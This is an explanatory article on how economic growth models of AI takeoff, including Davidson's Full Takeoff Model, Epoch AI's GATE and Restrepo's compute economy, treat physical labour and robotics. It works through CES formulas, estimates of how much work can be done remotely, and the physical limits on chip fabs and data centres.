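# Physical labour and robotics in economic growth models of AI takeoff

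## What is AI takeoff, and how do growth models represent work?

AI takeoff is the transition from AI with large but partial economic use to AI that can do all cognitive work. Economists and forecasters study it with growth models, which are sets of equations that relate an economy's output to its workers, machines and technology. In many of these models, AI replaces only cognitive work. But making houses, meals and microchips also takes physical work, such as lifting, cutting and carrying, and forecasts of growth during takeoff can change enormously depending on what the forecaster assumes about it.

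### Takeoff, AGI and transformative AI

There is no agreed definition of when takeoff starts or ends. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measures it from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100 percent. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from the necessary engineering and reorganisation, and could finish it within a year if they made it a priority. Davidson calls the 20 percent threshold fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as automated driving, might be enough to reach 5 percent, and by 50 percent AI might already have transformed the economy. He roughly estimates that at 20 percent, AI could add about 10 trillion dollars a year to a world output of 100 trillion, because about half of that output goes to human labour.

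Takeoff could instead be measured by how long annual GDP growth takes to rise from 5 percent to 30 percent. That is easier to measure, but Davidson points out that AI's abilities might grow explosively while bottlenecks hold GDP back. A bottleneck is an input or task whose scarcity limits output even when the others are plentiful. Physical labour is an obvious candidate, so the two measures of takeoff could differ by years.

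Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. A single working copy would count as AGI, but automating all cognitive work would also take enough computer chips to run a copy for every worker replaced. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) defines AGI in almost the same words, and neither definition requires the AI to have a body.

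Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Trammell and Korinek use a stricter definition, under which AI is transformative once it makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. Physical capital here covers machines, buildings, vehicles, robots and chips, all of which an economy can produce. AGI without robots might not meet the stricter definition if builders and nurses remained indispensable.

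### Growth rates and doubling times

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, call growth explosive when a year's world output exceeds 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. Comparing output with its earlier peak excludes recoveries from a crash, but the definition still includes one-off jumps. Suppose an economy has been growing at 3 percent a year, and AI then triples its output in three years. Growth over those years averages 44 percent a year, well above the 30 percent threshold. If growth then returns to 3 percent, the economy is permanently richer but takes as long to double as it did before AI.

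A lasting rise in the growth rate requires a feedback loop in which extra output is invested in more of whatever limits output. Two of Erdil and Besiroglu's three arguments for explosive growth include such a loop, because investment can keep enlarging the stock of AI workers. The other argument relies on a short burst of automation, and they note that the resulting surge in output might be temporary.

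The doubling time is ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by the continuous growth rate, which assumes that growth compounds at every instant. At 3 percent, output doubles in 23 years; at 30 percent, in 2.3 years. Davidson states growth rates this way, but Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold compares output year on year. A 30 percent increase over a year corresponds to a continuous rate of about 26 percent and a doubling time of 2.6 years. The two measures are close at ordinary growth rates but differ widely at very high ones. For example, a robot stock that doubles every year has an annual growth rate of 100 percent and a continuous rate of 69 percent.

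### From production functions to tasks

A production function is a formula that gives output for any combination of inputs. The simplest version has two, capital and labour:

Y = F(K, L)

Modellers usually assume constant returns to scale, so doubling both capital and labour doubles output. An economy can save part of its output and turn it into more capital, but it cannot manufacture people, and this difference matters throughout the study of takeoff. Trammell and Korinek explain that capital and labour are currently complements, or at best on the borderline between complements and substitutes, so the scarcer one limits output. Growth has therefore depended on technology that makes each worker more effective, which has advanced at about 2 percent a year in the developed world since the Industrial Revolution.

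Economists commonly estimate labour's weight in the production function from its share of income. Scheid (2026) reports a US labour share of 54.1 percent, the lowest since official records began after the Second World War. In a competitive economy, this would mean that 1 percent more labour raises output by about 0.54 percent.

A single quantity called "labour" is too coarse for modelling AI, which takes over some parts of a job and leaves the rest. The task-based framework instead treats an occupation as a bundle of tasks, and automation as moving a task from people to machines. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2003 paper by the economist David Autor and colleagues with popularising the framework. If machines take over a fifth of the tasks and the workers spread over the rest, each remaining task has 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times as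 many people on it. Once the machines produce far more than the people they replaced, how much further output can rise depends on how well one task can substitute for another.

### The elasticity of substitution

The usual way to write this down is the CES production function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"). With cognitive labour C and physical labour P as the inputs, it reads:

Y = A [α C^ρ + (1 − α) P^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

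A is general productivity and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on cognitive labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily firms can substitute one input for the other. If cognitive labour becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to physical labour, firms raise the ratio of cognitive to physical labour by σ percent. Some papers report ρ instead. Davidson's best guess for the strength of bottlenecks between tasks is ρ = −0.5, which is equivalent to σ = 2/3.

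A simple example shows how much depends on this number. Suppose the two kinds of labour have equal weight (α = 0.5), there is one unit of each, and A is 1, so output is also 1. AI then multiplies cognitive labour while physical labour stays fixed.

| σ | ρ | Output with 100 times the cognitive labour | Output with 10,000 times | Cognitive labour's share of income at 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
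| 0.5 | −1 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1% |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 30 | 2,550 | 91% |

With σ at 0.5, output can never more than double. The ceiling is (1 − α)^(1/ρ), which contains no term for the amount of cognitive labour, so more or better AI workers cannot raise it. Only more physical labour or higher general productivity can. With σ at 2 there is no ceiling, and abundant cognitive labour largely makes up for scarce physical labour. The middle row is the borderline case, in which the formula reduces to the Cobb-Douglas function, C^α P^(1−α). Output there has no ceiling either, but it grows more slowly than cognitive labour does.

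Matthew Barnett of the research institute Epoch AI gives a historical example for each side of σ = 1. Farming made up most of GDP in many pre-industrial societies, but its share shrank as machines made it vastly more productive, and it is now 1 or 2 percent in the United States. An input behaves this way when σ is below 1. In contrast, the British textile industry became a larger part of the economy during the Industrial Revolution as powered looms and spinning machines made cloth cheap.

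An elasticity describes a particular pair of inputs, so the evidence on capital and labour does not settle the value for cognitive and physical labour. The formula also assumes that σ stays constant whatever the ratio of the two inputs, but nobody has observed an economy with 100 times today's cognitive labour and the same amount of physical labour. Erdil and Besiroglu point out more generally that predictions of explosive growth extrapolate economic models beyond the range in which anyone has validated them.

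### Where the cognitive part of a job ends

To use the formula, a modeller has to divide work into cognitive labour (C) and physical labour (P), and most jobs contain both. Cognitive labour is any part of the work that the human brain does, or that someone could in principle do remotely. Physical labour is the rest, which needs a body. In Davidson's example of a plumber, cognitive labour includes taking in the sights and sounds of the fault, choosing a plan to fix it and deciding from second to second which movement to make. Physical labour includes being under the sink and turning the wrench.

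This counts much of what people think of as manual skill as cognitive labour. *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026) describes perceiving a cluttered room and threading a needle as among the hardest unsolved problems in robotics and computer vision. On Davidson's definition, AGI would have solved the perception and control problems in both tasks. It could control a suitable robot about as well as a plumber controls their own hands, but someone would still have to build the robot. "Robot" here means any machine that does physical work under AI control, whether or not it looks human. A cognitive-labour-only model is one in which AI takes over cognitive labour but nobody builds the robots to replace human hands.

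Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga separate cognitive from physical work differently than Davidson does. They split the task "diagnose and repair heating systems" into a diagnosis, which is cognitively complex but purely digital, and a repair, which is cognitively simple but hands-on. They then grade physical difficulty in five steps, from purely digital work, through sensing and moving about, handling objects in a controlled workspace, and handling them in an unpredictable one, to work in which a five-second pause would cause failure. They count real-time hand-eye coordination towards physical difficulty, whereas Davidson treats the decision-making part of it as cognitive. Analysts using different definitions could therefore report different cognitive shares for plumbing even if they agreed on what the work involves.

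Remote work is narrower than cognitive labour on either account. Barnett defines it as work that a person can perform entirely from home with a computer, digital tools and an internet connection. A plumber can write invoices from home but has to be on site to diagnose a problem under a sink, even though the diagnosis is entirely cognitive. The remote share of work is therefore a lower bound on the cognitive share, and the remaining work is not all physical labour.

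### How much work needs a body?

Most estimates start from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes about 1,000 occupations and breaks them into nearly 19,000 tasks. Barnett had the language model GPT-4o label each task and found that people could do 34 percent of them remotely. Only 13 percent of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labelled remote, and 18 percent had all of their top three labelled remote.

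These numbers differ from the best-known estimate. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, found that people could do 37 percent of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs accounted for 46 percent of wages. Part of the gap comes from the method. Dingel and Neiman used surveys of workers to rule out occupations that met any of fifteen conditions, such as most workers being outdoors every day, or handling and moving objects being very important to the job. They counted every remaining occupation as feasible from home, so they call their result an upper bound. Barnett instead required occupations to pass on every one of their top tasks. In law, for example, Dingel and Neiman class 97 percent of jobs as feasible from home, but when Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, sorted tasks into digital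 and physical, they classed only 70 percent of legal work as digital.

Another reason, Barnett suggests, is that the pandemic lowered the standard for an acceptable remote service. Teaching is the clearest case. Dingel and Neiman coded 98 percent of the 8.8 million US teachers as able to work from home, at a time when schools were teaching remotely. Reversing that judgement would cut their estimate by about six percentage points. Actual practice is closer to Barnett's stricter count. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Requirements Survey*, telework was available to 14.7 percent of US workers in 2025, though that figure also reflects what employers choose to offer.

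Estimates of how much work language models could help with also depend on whether they count tasks or hours. An influential earlier study's method implies that language models could help with 44 percent of a massage therapist's tasks, such as treatment plans, records and referrals. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that these tasks fill only 16 percent of the therapist's working hours. So 34 percent of tasks need not account for 34 percent of hours, let alone wages.

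Researchers who count hours and ask only whether the activity is physical get a much larger non-physical share. McKinsey Global Institute's *Agents, robots, and us* puts physical work at about 35 percent of US work hours and non-physical work at about two-thirds, nearly the reverse of Barnett's split. Work that is non-physical but not remote, such as teaching fractions in a classroom, helps to explain the difference. Physical work is also unevenly spread, taking up more than half the working time of about 40 percent of US workers, including drivers, cooks, construction workers and healthcare aides. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's estimate is in between. They find that 40.2 percent of labour time, weighted by economic importance, goes to tasks that are purely digital, within current AI's cognitive reach and free of regulatory barriers. Since these tasks must meet all three conditions, the share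 that is purely digital must be at least that high.

The estimates probably differ mostly because they use different tests, not because of careless labelling. For *Working with AI* (2025), Microsoft researchers had GPT-5 judge whether each O\*NET task requires touching or moving objects or people. Two human annotators agreed with it on 183 and 184 of 200 sampled tasks, slightly more often than they agreed with each other. People and models sort tasks in much the same way when the test is clear. None of the estimates uses Davidson's test, which would also count the thinking in hands-on tasks as cognitive work. A sensible α for the United States could therefore be anywhere from about a third to well over two-thirds.

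The remote share is lower for the world as a whole. Dingel and Neiman applied their classification to 85 other countries and found that those with less than a third of US income per head may have only half as many jobs that can be done from home. In a CEPR column, they also warned against reading any such share as a share of output, because jobs that can be done at home and jobs that cannot probably complement each other in important ways. In the CES formula, this means that σ may well be low, and α alone does not determine how far output can rise.

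## How do cognitive-labour-only models work, and where does physical labour go?

The best-known models of takeoff have some capital and a single kind of labour, which AI gradually takes over. They do not separate cognitive from physical labour, although a production function easily could. Modellers weight these terms using data that include the wages of bricklayers and nurses, so physical work is somewhere in the equations whether or not they meant to include it. Its place in the equations largely determines how much growth the model can produce.

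### From training compute to automated tasks

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, built the Full Takeoff Model to estimate how long takeoff would last. At the time, he judged that AI could readily automate less than 1 percent of cognitive tasks. The model's main variable is the effective compute in the largest training run. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that the chips perform, and "effective" means that better algorithms count as extra operations. One operation with 2025 software, for example, might be worth ten with 2020 software. Three factors multiply together:

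Effective compute = software quality × operations per dollar × dollars spent

The size of a training run, measured by the equivalent number of operations with 2020 software, determines the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, 10^32 operations produce AI that can do 20 percent of tasks, and 10^36 produce AGI. That is a gap of a factor of 10,000, though he thought any factor from 10 to 100 million was plausible. Automating a task also requires enough chips to replace everyone who does it, but it doesn't require robots. In his simulations, a shortage of chips rarely held up automation.

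Automation then feeds into three CES production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, all three use capital, labour, effective compute, a level of automation and general productivity. Part of the output of goods pays for more capital and chips in the next period. Hardware research makes computing cheaper, and software research makes algorithms more efficient. All of this enlarges the next training run, which automates more tasks. Labour and general productivity follow paths that the modeller sets in advance.

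Extra compute feeds back in two ways. A larger training run widens the range of tasks AI can do, and more chips allow more AI workers to do the tasks AI can already do. In the best-guess scenario, Davidson found that these loops shortened takeoff from about 12 years to about 5. He assumed that investment would speed up once AI could automate about 6 percent of tasks and investors "woke up" to its potential, rather than modelling investment as a response to profits.

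### What partial automation adds to output

In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson explained the effect on GDP with a toy version that has no capital. When AI automates a share x of tasks, each remaining task gets 1/(1 − x) times as many workers. Firms would not have automated the other tasks unless AI could raise output on them by at least as much, so total output rises by at least the same factor.

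To find the most that output could rise, let the number of AI workers grow without limit. When ρ is negative, the automated tasks then drop out of the CES formula, and only the human tasks limit output:

Y = [(1 − x) × (1/(1 − x))^ρ]^(1/ρ) = 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

At Davidson's best guess of ρ = −0.5, the exponent is 3, so automating half of all tasks would multiply output by between 2 and 8. Output would double because people concentrate on half as many tasks, and unlimited AI on the automated tasks would multiply it by another 4. The last column of the table shows the maximum with stronger bottlenecks.

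| Share of tasks automated | Minimum rise in output | Maximum at ρ = −0.5 | Maximum at ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times | 1.56 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times | 4 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times | 16 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1,000 times | 100 times |

The maximum is very sensitive to ρ, and Davidson called his evidence on the strength of bottlenecks only weakly relevant. Even the minimum depends on displaced workers moving immediately to tasks AI cannot do. If those tasks are mostly physical, workers such as accountants and programmers would have to become competent at jobs such as roofing and care work.

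As x approaches 100 percent, the maximum goes to infinity. With every task automated, output in the toy version is proportional to the number of AIs. Any ceiling on a fully automated economy must come from an input that AI cannot replace, which in the Full Takeoff Model is capital.

### Capital as the ceiling

The full model reserves a fixed share of tasks for machines and equipment. Neither people nor AI can do these tasks, so even unlimited AGI can raise output only by a limited amount. In his Open Philanthropy summary, Davidson made a "wild guess" that if AI automated all cognitive tasks and the world had unlimited AGIs but no additional capital, GDP would rise about sixfold and the rate of hardware research about a hundredfold.

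A footnote in the longer *Takeoff speeds report* puts the limit for GDP at about 4 times instead. A simple CES function gives this limit if capital does half of all tasks and ρ is −0.5, since 0.5^(1/ρ) = 0.5^(−2) = 4. With the same capital share, a limit of 6 times requires a slightly weaker bottleneck, with ρ at about −0.39. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the guess.

The figure of 100 for hardware research is harder to reach. Davidson gave capital a smaller share of tasks there, 30 percent, but at ρ = −0.5 this raises the ceiling only to about 11. A hundredfold rise also requires a ρ of about −0.26, which means that researchers can make up for scarce equipment much more easily than the rest of the economy can. Much of the gap between the two guesses therefore comes from a judgement about how much clever researchers could achieve with fixed laboratories. In software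 research, the computing power available for experiments takes the place of capital.

These ceilings apply only while capital stays fixed, but in the model capital grows. According to an appendix to the *Takeoff speeds report*, output and investment in physical capital both jump at first after AI automates cognitive work. Cognitive work then becomes so abundant that adding more hardly raises output, which now depends on the supply of capital, and the growth of capital levels off. That growth picks up again only as general productivity improves. But productivity follows a preset path, because Davidson did not model AI doing research outside computing, so physical capital in the model takes many decades to start doubling every year.

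Davidson called this unrealistically long. He expected that billions of AGIs could design robot factories much sooner, and that these factories could copy themselves within a year. He therefore thought robots would remove the model's main limit on growth, but his equations could not represent them.

### Where the plumber's hands go

Davidson's definition of a cognitive task leaves out what he calls "pure physical labour", such as a plumber turning a wrench. One would expect to find this work in some other part of the model. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives a simplified equation for world output, without the CES bottlenecks:

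Y = K^0.5 × L^(0.5(1 − f)) × C^(0.5f)

K is physical capital, L is the number of human workers, C is the effective compute used to run AIs, and f is the share of cognitive tasks that AI has automated. When f is 0, the compute term disappears and people do all the labour. When f is 1, the labour term disappears and output depends only on capital and compute. The exponents always add up to one and none of them belongs to physical labour, so after full automation people add nothing to output in the model, even through physical work.

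Davidson deliberately built a model that "completely ignores tasks that require physical labour", as he writes in a footnote, so every task belongs either to capital or to cognitive labour. In the appendix, he adds that a better model would have a second process in which robotics automates physical labour.

About half of world output goes to workers, for both physical and cognitive labour. Davidson's report assigns all of that half to cognitive labour. He acknowledged that this was too high for the world economy, though he cared more about the share in the semiconductor industry. The model therefore leaves physical labour off its list of tasks but includes physical workers' wages in the weight of the cognitive tasks. When AI automates all the cognitive tasks in the model, it also takes over the economic value of physical work.

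Davidson suggested treating hardware research differently, with any non-cognitive labour probably counting as a task done by capital. Applying this to the whole economy would lower the ceiling on output. If a third of labour income pays for physical work, cognitive labour accounts for a third of output instead of half, and the other two-thirds depends on inputs AI cannot supply. At ρ = −0.5, the ceiling with unlimited AGI then falls from 4 times current output to (2/3)^(−2), or 2.25 times.

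The same problem affects his estimate that automating 20 percent of tasks would be worth 10 trillion dollars a year, a fifth of all labour income. In a footnote to the Open Philanthropy summary, he concedes this is a bit high because many tasks have a physical component. He also expects AI to do more of each task than the people it replaces, which would raise the figure.

The limits of the physical world also affect Davidson's estimate of AGI's advantage over human workers. He gave AGI a threefold advantage because it needs no sleep or leisure, and a twofold advantage for motivation. For research, he multiplied these by a further 10 for faster thinking, for a total of 60. He left out the factor of 10 for the production of goods because he doubted that thinking speed would help much there, so the total is 6.

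### GATE and its digital workers

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, follows a similar chain from investment to compute, automation, output and further investment. The main difference is that an imaginary planner, rather than a preset growth rate, determines investment. The planner divides output among consumption, chips, AI research and other capital to maximise the value of consumption over time. Expanding the stock of chips or other capital quickly costs extra, so the planner doesn't build everything at once.

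In *GATE*, Epoch's researchers call the AIs that take over labour "digital workers". Training compute determines which tasks they can do, and the compute available for running them determines how many there are. Users can set how much compute full automation requires. Once the economy has that much, digital workers can do every labour task, from tax returns to roofing, and the model includes no stock of robots. The researchers acknowledge as a limitation that the model does not capture how the difficulty of automating a task might depend on whether it is manual or cognitive.

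The order in which people lose their tasks therefore depends only on how much computation each task requires. In one of the two labour-market scenarios, displaced workers move smoothly to tasks AI has not yet automated, so the last tasks left to them are those that require the most computation, whether or not they are physical.

*GATE* includes several physical limits but leaves out the extra capital that robots need to do physical work. Production requires ordinary capital as well as labour, and users can add a resource such as land that investment cannot increase. The model also allows for limits on energy and for the heat that large-scale computing would give off. A firm that hires a human roofer has to supply only a ladder and a nail gun, while a digital roofer also needs a body. Automating the job should therefore raise the amount of capital per worker, but in *GATE* it raises only the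 amount of compute. This omission matters a great deal unless robots turn out to be cheap and quick to build compared with chips.

Epoch's model leaves out productivity growth from research unrelated to AI, so AI cannot make robot bodies cheaper within the model either. A digital workforce could improve its own chips and algorithms but could not invent a better robot arm.

### Restrepo's economy of compute

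Physical work gets an explicit assumption from Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*. The paper describes the long-run behaviour of an economy in which compute can perform all economically valuable work. For each type of work, the amount done is:

X = L + Q/c

L is the human labour on that work, Q is the compute devoted to it, and c is the compute needed to replace one unit of human labour. If c is infinite, only people can do the work. Restrepo assumes that c eventually becomes finite for every type of work, which is his definition of AGI, and that the total supply of compute keeps growing without limit.

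Laying bricks takes more than computation. Restrepo responds that computer systems can control machines where a job requires it. Where appropriate, he reinterprets Q as a bundle of computation and energy that computers use for both cognitive and physical work.

The main result depends on a distinction between bottleneck and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires either an unlimited increase in the amount of that work or an extra unit of it to become infinitely valuable. Work is supplementary if output can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. Restrepo proves that the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, though it may leave some supplementary work to people. After that, output is the sum of what people and compute each contribute, so neither limits the other's contribution, and output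 grows at the same rate as compute.

For example, suppose the output of houses is the square root of design × building, so the two inputs have equal weight. AI needs 1 unit of compute to produce a unit of design and 4 to produce a unit of building. There are 100 people, who can do either, and 10,000 units of compute.

People are most useful where they save the most compute, so they all work in building, where they do work that would otherwise take 400 units of compute. The economy has the equivalent of 10,400 units of compute, and the best split between design and building yields 2,600 units of output. If compute doubles, output rises to 5,100. Each person earns 1 unit of output, the amount four units of compute could produce, both before and after the doubling. Labour's share of income falls from 3.8 percent to 2 percent, and it approaches zero as compute keeps growing. The example illustrates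 Restrepo's general conclusions that wages stay positive but stop growing with the economy, and that nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of compute.

Now suppose there are no robots, so c is infinite for building. All 100 people build, all the compute goes to design, and output is 1,000. Doubling the compute raises output by only 41 percent, to 1,414. Removing robots also reverses the forecast for wages, which now rise from 5 to about 7 because builders receive half of all income however much compute there is.

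The assumption also matters a lot in the real economy. Restrepo's examples of bottleneck work include feeding and sheltering people, producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and delivering goods, much of which is physical. Language models can already attempt several of his examples of supplementary work, such as literature, design and customer support. If robots lagged far behind, AI might automate much of the supplementary work first and leave many of the bottlenecks to people.

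Restrepo's evidence that compute will keep growing also concerns chips. He cites estimates that the world's computing capacity rose a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, and that it could eventually reach 10^54 operations per second. But if Q includes whatever a computer needs to do physical work, chip trends don't measure Q's growth. Suppose that building a house takes computation and robot time in fixed proportions, and that compute doubles every year while robots double every five. The amount of building that machines can do then doubles only every five years. Restrepo's long-run theorem still holds, because it only requires Q to keep growing, but a growth rate inferred from chip production would be wrong, as would any date based on it.

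Restrepo extends the argument to science and again finds that AI automates all the bottleneck work, so the growth of compute determines the pace of progress. This can sustain exponential growth even if the population shrinks, but not growth that accelerates to infinity. Laboratory work also requires physical labour, so the extension relies on the same assumption about machines.

### Three ways to leave out physical labour

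Some models avoid the problem of physical labour by leaving out the production of goods. An appendix to the *Takeoff speeds report* considers a fixed stock of chips running AGIs that only improve their own algorithms. The outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

Suppose 1,000 AGIs take a year to double the cumulative effort. If r is 1.25, Davidson's central estimate, software becomes 2.4 times as efficient, and the same chips can run about 2,400 AGIs. The next doubling takes twice as much work, but the larger workforce finishes it in about ten months. If r were 0.8, the second doubling would take almost 14 months. Progress therefore speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. Davidson put the chance of such a "software-only singularity" at roughly 65 percent, and guessed that it would make AI's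 cognitive output about 300 times larger before it ended. He got his estimate of r by halving a figure based on progress in image recognition, so it is rough.

This model includes no physical labour. Physical constraints matter only because the number of chips is fixed, which also limits experiments. When Davidson analysed hardware research, he had to include equipment, which made the condition for accelerating progress stricter, as r multiplied by the non-capital share of research must now exceed 1. His estimates gave 5 × 0.7 = 3.5, well above 1, but factories would still have to manufacture each new chip design.

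Takeoff models therefore leave out robotics in three different ways:

- (a) Excluded. People or a fixed stock of capital keep doing the physical work, and AI takes over only the cognitive part. The Full Takeoff Model would belong here if Davidson had counted physical labour as a task of capital, as he suggested for hardware research. Models of this kind give too little growth if robots arrive.
- (b) Absorbed. AI takes over physical labour along with everything else, and the economy does not have to build a separate stock of robots first. *GATE* and Restrepo's model both do this, although Restrepo says so openly. The Full Takeoff Model does it through its income shares. Models of this kind give too much growth for as long as robots are scarce.
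- (c) Research only. The model covers AI research and has no production of goods, as in the software-only singularity. It can show how fast AI improves but gives no figure for GDP.

To get a growth rate from a research-only model, a forecaster has to add a production function and then decide who or what does the physical work.

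## Why do modellers leave robotics out, and are their reasons sound?

Most modellers who leave robots out do so knowingly. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model has no robots in it, although he expected robot factories to remove its main limit on growth. He and Rose Hadshar have since described, in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), how robots and factories might make more robots and factories at an accelerating rate. But Davidson and MacAskill suggest, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, that this "industrial explosion" gets about 1 percent of the attention that the intelligence explosion gets, in which AI progress accelerates because AI does AI research.

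Modellers can defend leaving out robotics by arguing that AI research is mostly desk work, that AI will take over cognitive tasks first, that robots will follow from AGI anyway, or that nobody knows enough about robots to model them. The first is a good reason to build a narrow model of AI research, but none of these reasons supports a GDP forecast that leaves out both robots and the people who do physical work.

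### AI research as desk work

Davidson wanted to know how fast AI's abilities would grow. He focused on the transition to AGI rather than its aftermath because he thought a fast takeoff was most likely to start then. He defined takeoff by AI's capabilities rather than its impact, so it could finish while roofers and nurses were all still working as usual.

He expected AI's impact to lag behind its capabilities, mainly because people would delay deploying it. He thought the delays would be short in AI research and chip production, which don't deal with customers and so face fewer regulations and less public hostility. That is plausible for regulation, but someone still has to build and equip a chip factory even if no regulator objects.

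Davidson's own numbers show how much AI progress depends on building things. In his projection without AI automation, the effective compute of the largest training run has three lasting sources of growth. The table gives each source's share of the total growth rate, calculated from his doubling times. It leaves out a temporary boost from devoting more of the world's existing chips to a single run.

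| Source of growth | Doubling time | Share of growth | Main physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | 2.2 years | 40% | Keeping existing chips running |
| More operations per dollar | about 3 years | 30% | Testing new chips and re-equipping fabs |
| More spending on chips | about 3 years | 30% | Building fabs, power plants and data centres |

Without the growth in spending, training runs would grow about 30 percent more slowly, and any gap in capabilities would take about 40 percent longer to cross. Davidson based his spending figure on the growth of semiconductor revenue, the time needed to build a fab, and the expansion of munitions production in wartime. All of this evidence comes from industries where people did the physical work, so the model still depends on builders and factory workers, through a growth rate that Davidson set in advance.

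### The physical needs of AI progress

The three rows of the table correspond to three feedback loops, which need very different amounts of physical work.

AI can improve its own software without anyone building anything new. People only have to keep the existing data centres and power plants running, and companies design data centres to need very little labour (Quartz, 2026). A lack of robots would therefore hardly slow a few months of rapid software progress. Davidson expected AI to go from AGI to superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at virtually all cognitive tasks) probably in less than a year, largely through software.

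Over a longer period, chips wear out and power plants need parts. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate when AI could maintain and expand its own infrastructure without people. Ajeya Cotra, who works for the AI evaluator METR, guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She would like someone to map the whole production chain and track how that number changes.

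The second loop, in which AI improves chip design, starts as desk work but then depends on a fab, because a new design adds no computing power until it is manufactured. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* explains that engineers have to run wafers through thousands of process steps, analyse the failures, adjust the settings and try again. An AI that analysed every failure perfectly would still have to wait for the wafers. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a significant fab upgrade takes about two years.

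That is hard to reconcile with some of Davidson's results. In the median of his simulations, operations per dollar double every 0.3 years a year before AI can automate all cognitive tasks. The model includes a delay between hardware research and production, but improvements that fast would still have to come mostly from designs that existing fabs could make, or from workers re-equipping fabs much faster than they do now.

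Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics, points out that fabs also depend on thousands of specialists in Taiwan who know which settings a particular machine needs, and that much of this knowledge is not written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart production. Knowing the right setting is cognitive labour, though, so the problem is getting the knowledge to the AI rather than building robots. Cotra replies that companies would have good commercial reasons to train AI on these tasks, and that a capable enough AI could also learn them by trial and error.

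The third loop, in which AI pays for more fabs, power plants and data centres, needs a great deal of physical work. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre takes one to two years to build, and that a very large one or a power plant takes two to three. Goldman Sachs projected that US data centres would need 72 gigawatts of new generating capacity through 2030, and concluded that finding enough workers might be harder than getting the hardware (Fortune, 2026).

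Money can solve some of these shortages more easily than others. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* estimates that power generation is only about 7 percent of a data centre's cost, so a company might pay double for turbines that arrive sooner, which would encourage manufacturers to make more. But electricians can't be manufactured, and the essay suggests that labour might become the most acute shortage.

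Nobody seems to have made a serious estimate of labour's share of costs along the whole AI supply chain, from the mines to the data centres. The partial figures differ widely because they measure different things:

- *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) gives labour 66 percent of the income of the AI sector, compared with 70 percent for the whole economy. It takes the difference from data on information and communication technology, an industry that employs a lot of programmers and few bricklayers.
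- McKinsey figures in the Quartz article imply that construction workers will receive about 9 percent of a projected 6.7 trillion dollars of data-centre investment by 2030. Another 4.3 trillion goes to technology developers and the makers of chips, servers and storage, who have workers of their own to pay.
- FRED's *Labor Share for Manufacturing* publishes an official series for US makers of semiconductors and other electronic components. It starts at 36.5 percent in 1987, and it combines the pay of engineers with that of technicians.

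None of these figures separates cognitive from physical labour. Physical labour can matter even when it is a small share of costs, if it is hard to replace. Suppose builders account for 9 percent of the cost of data centres, their number stays fixed, and every other input increases tenfold. If the elasticity of substitution σ is 1, companies can build 8.1 times as much. If σ is 0.5, they can build 5.5 times as much, and if it is close to zero, they can build hardly any more. Over a year or two, σ is probably low, because extra servers are a poor substitute for the workers who wire them.

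AI companies can get round this by hiring builders away from other projects. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects investors in automated production to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. An industry with a small part of the workforce can keep hiring this way for years, so AI could continue to improve even if no robots existed. But moving workers between industries does not give the economy as a whole any more of them. When an electrician leaves a hospital project for a data centre, AI gains computing power but the hospital opens late.

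The desk-work argument therefore justifies leaving robots out of models of software progress, at least over a year or so. It is weaker for chip design, and it fails for expanding computing capacity, although AI companies can delay the problem by paying higher wages. It has no bearing on how fast GDP would grow.

### Will AI take over cognitive tasks first?

Davidson and Hadshar argue in a note for Forethought that physical automation will come later than cognitive automation, because cognitive tasks are less varied, especially in key areas such as AI research. Cognitive tasks also leave plenty of potential training data, such as documents and meeting notes, whereas data on physical tasks are expensive to collect. Finally, cognitive tasks take place entirely on computers, away from the many awkward details of the physical world.

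The technologies behind cognitive automation are probably improving faster too. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and that the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less. They guess that the efficiency of robot technology doubles every one to four years, a range so wide that robots could be improving faster than chips. If these rates held for five years, a dollar would buy at least 180 times as much AI work, but only 2.4 to 32 times as much robot work.

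AI can also spread faster than robots. A company can run millions of copies of a powerful AI almost immediately after training it, but manufacturing millions of robots takes years, even with a perfect design.

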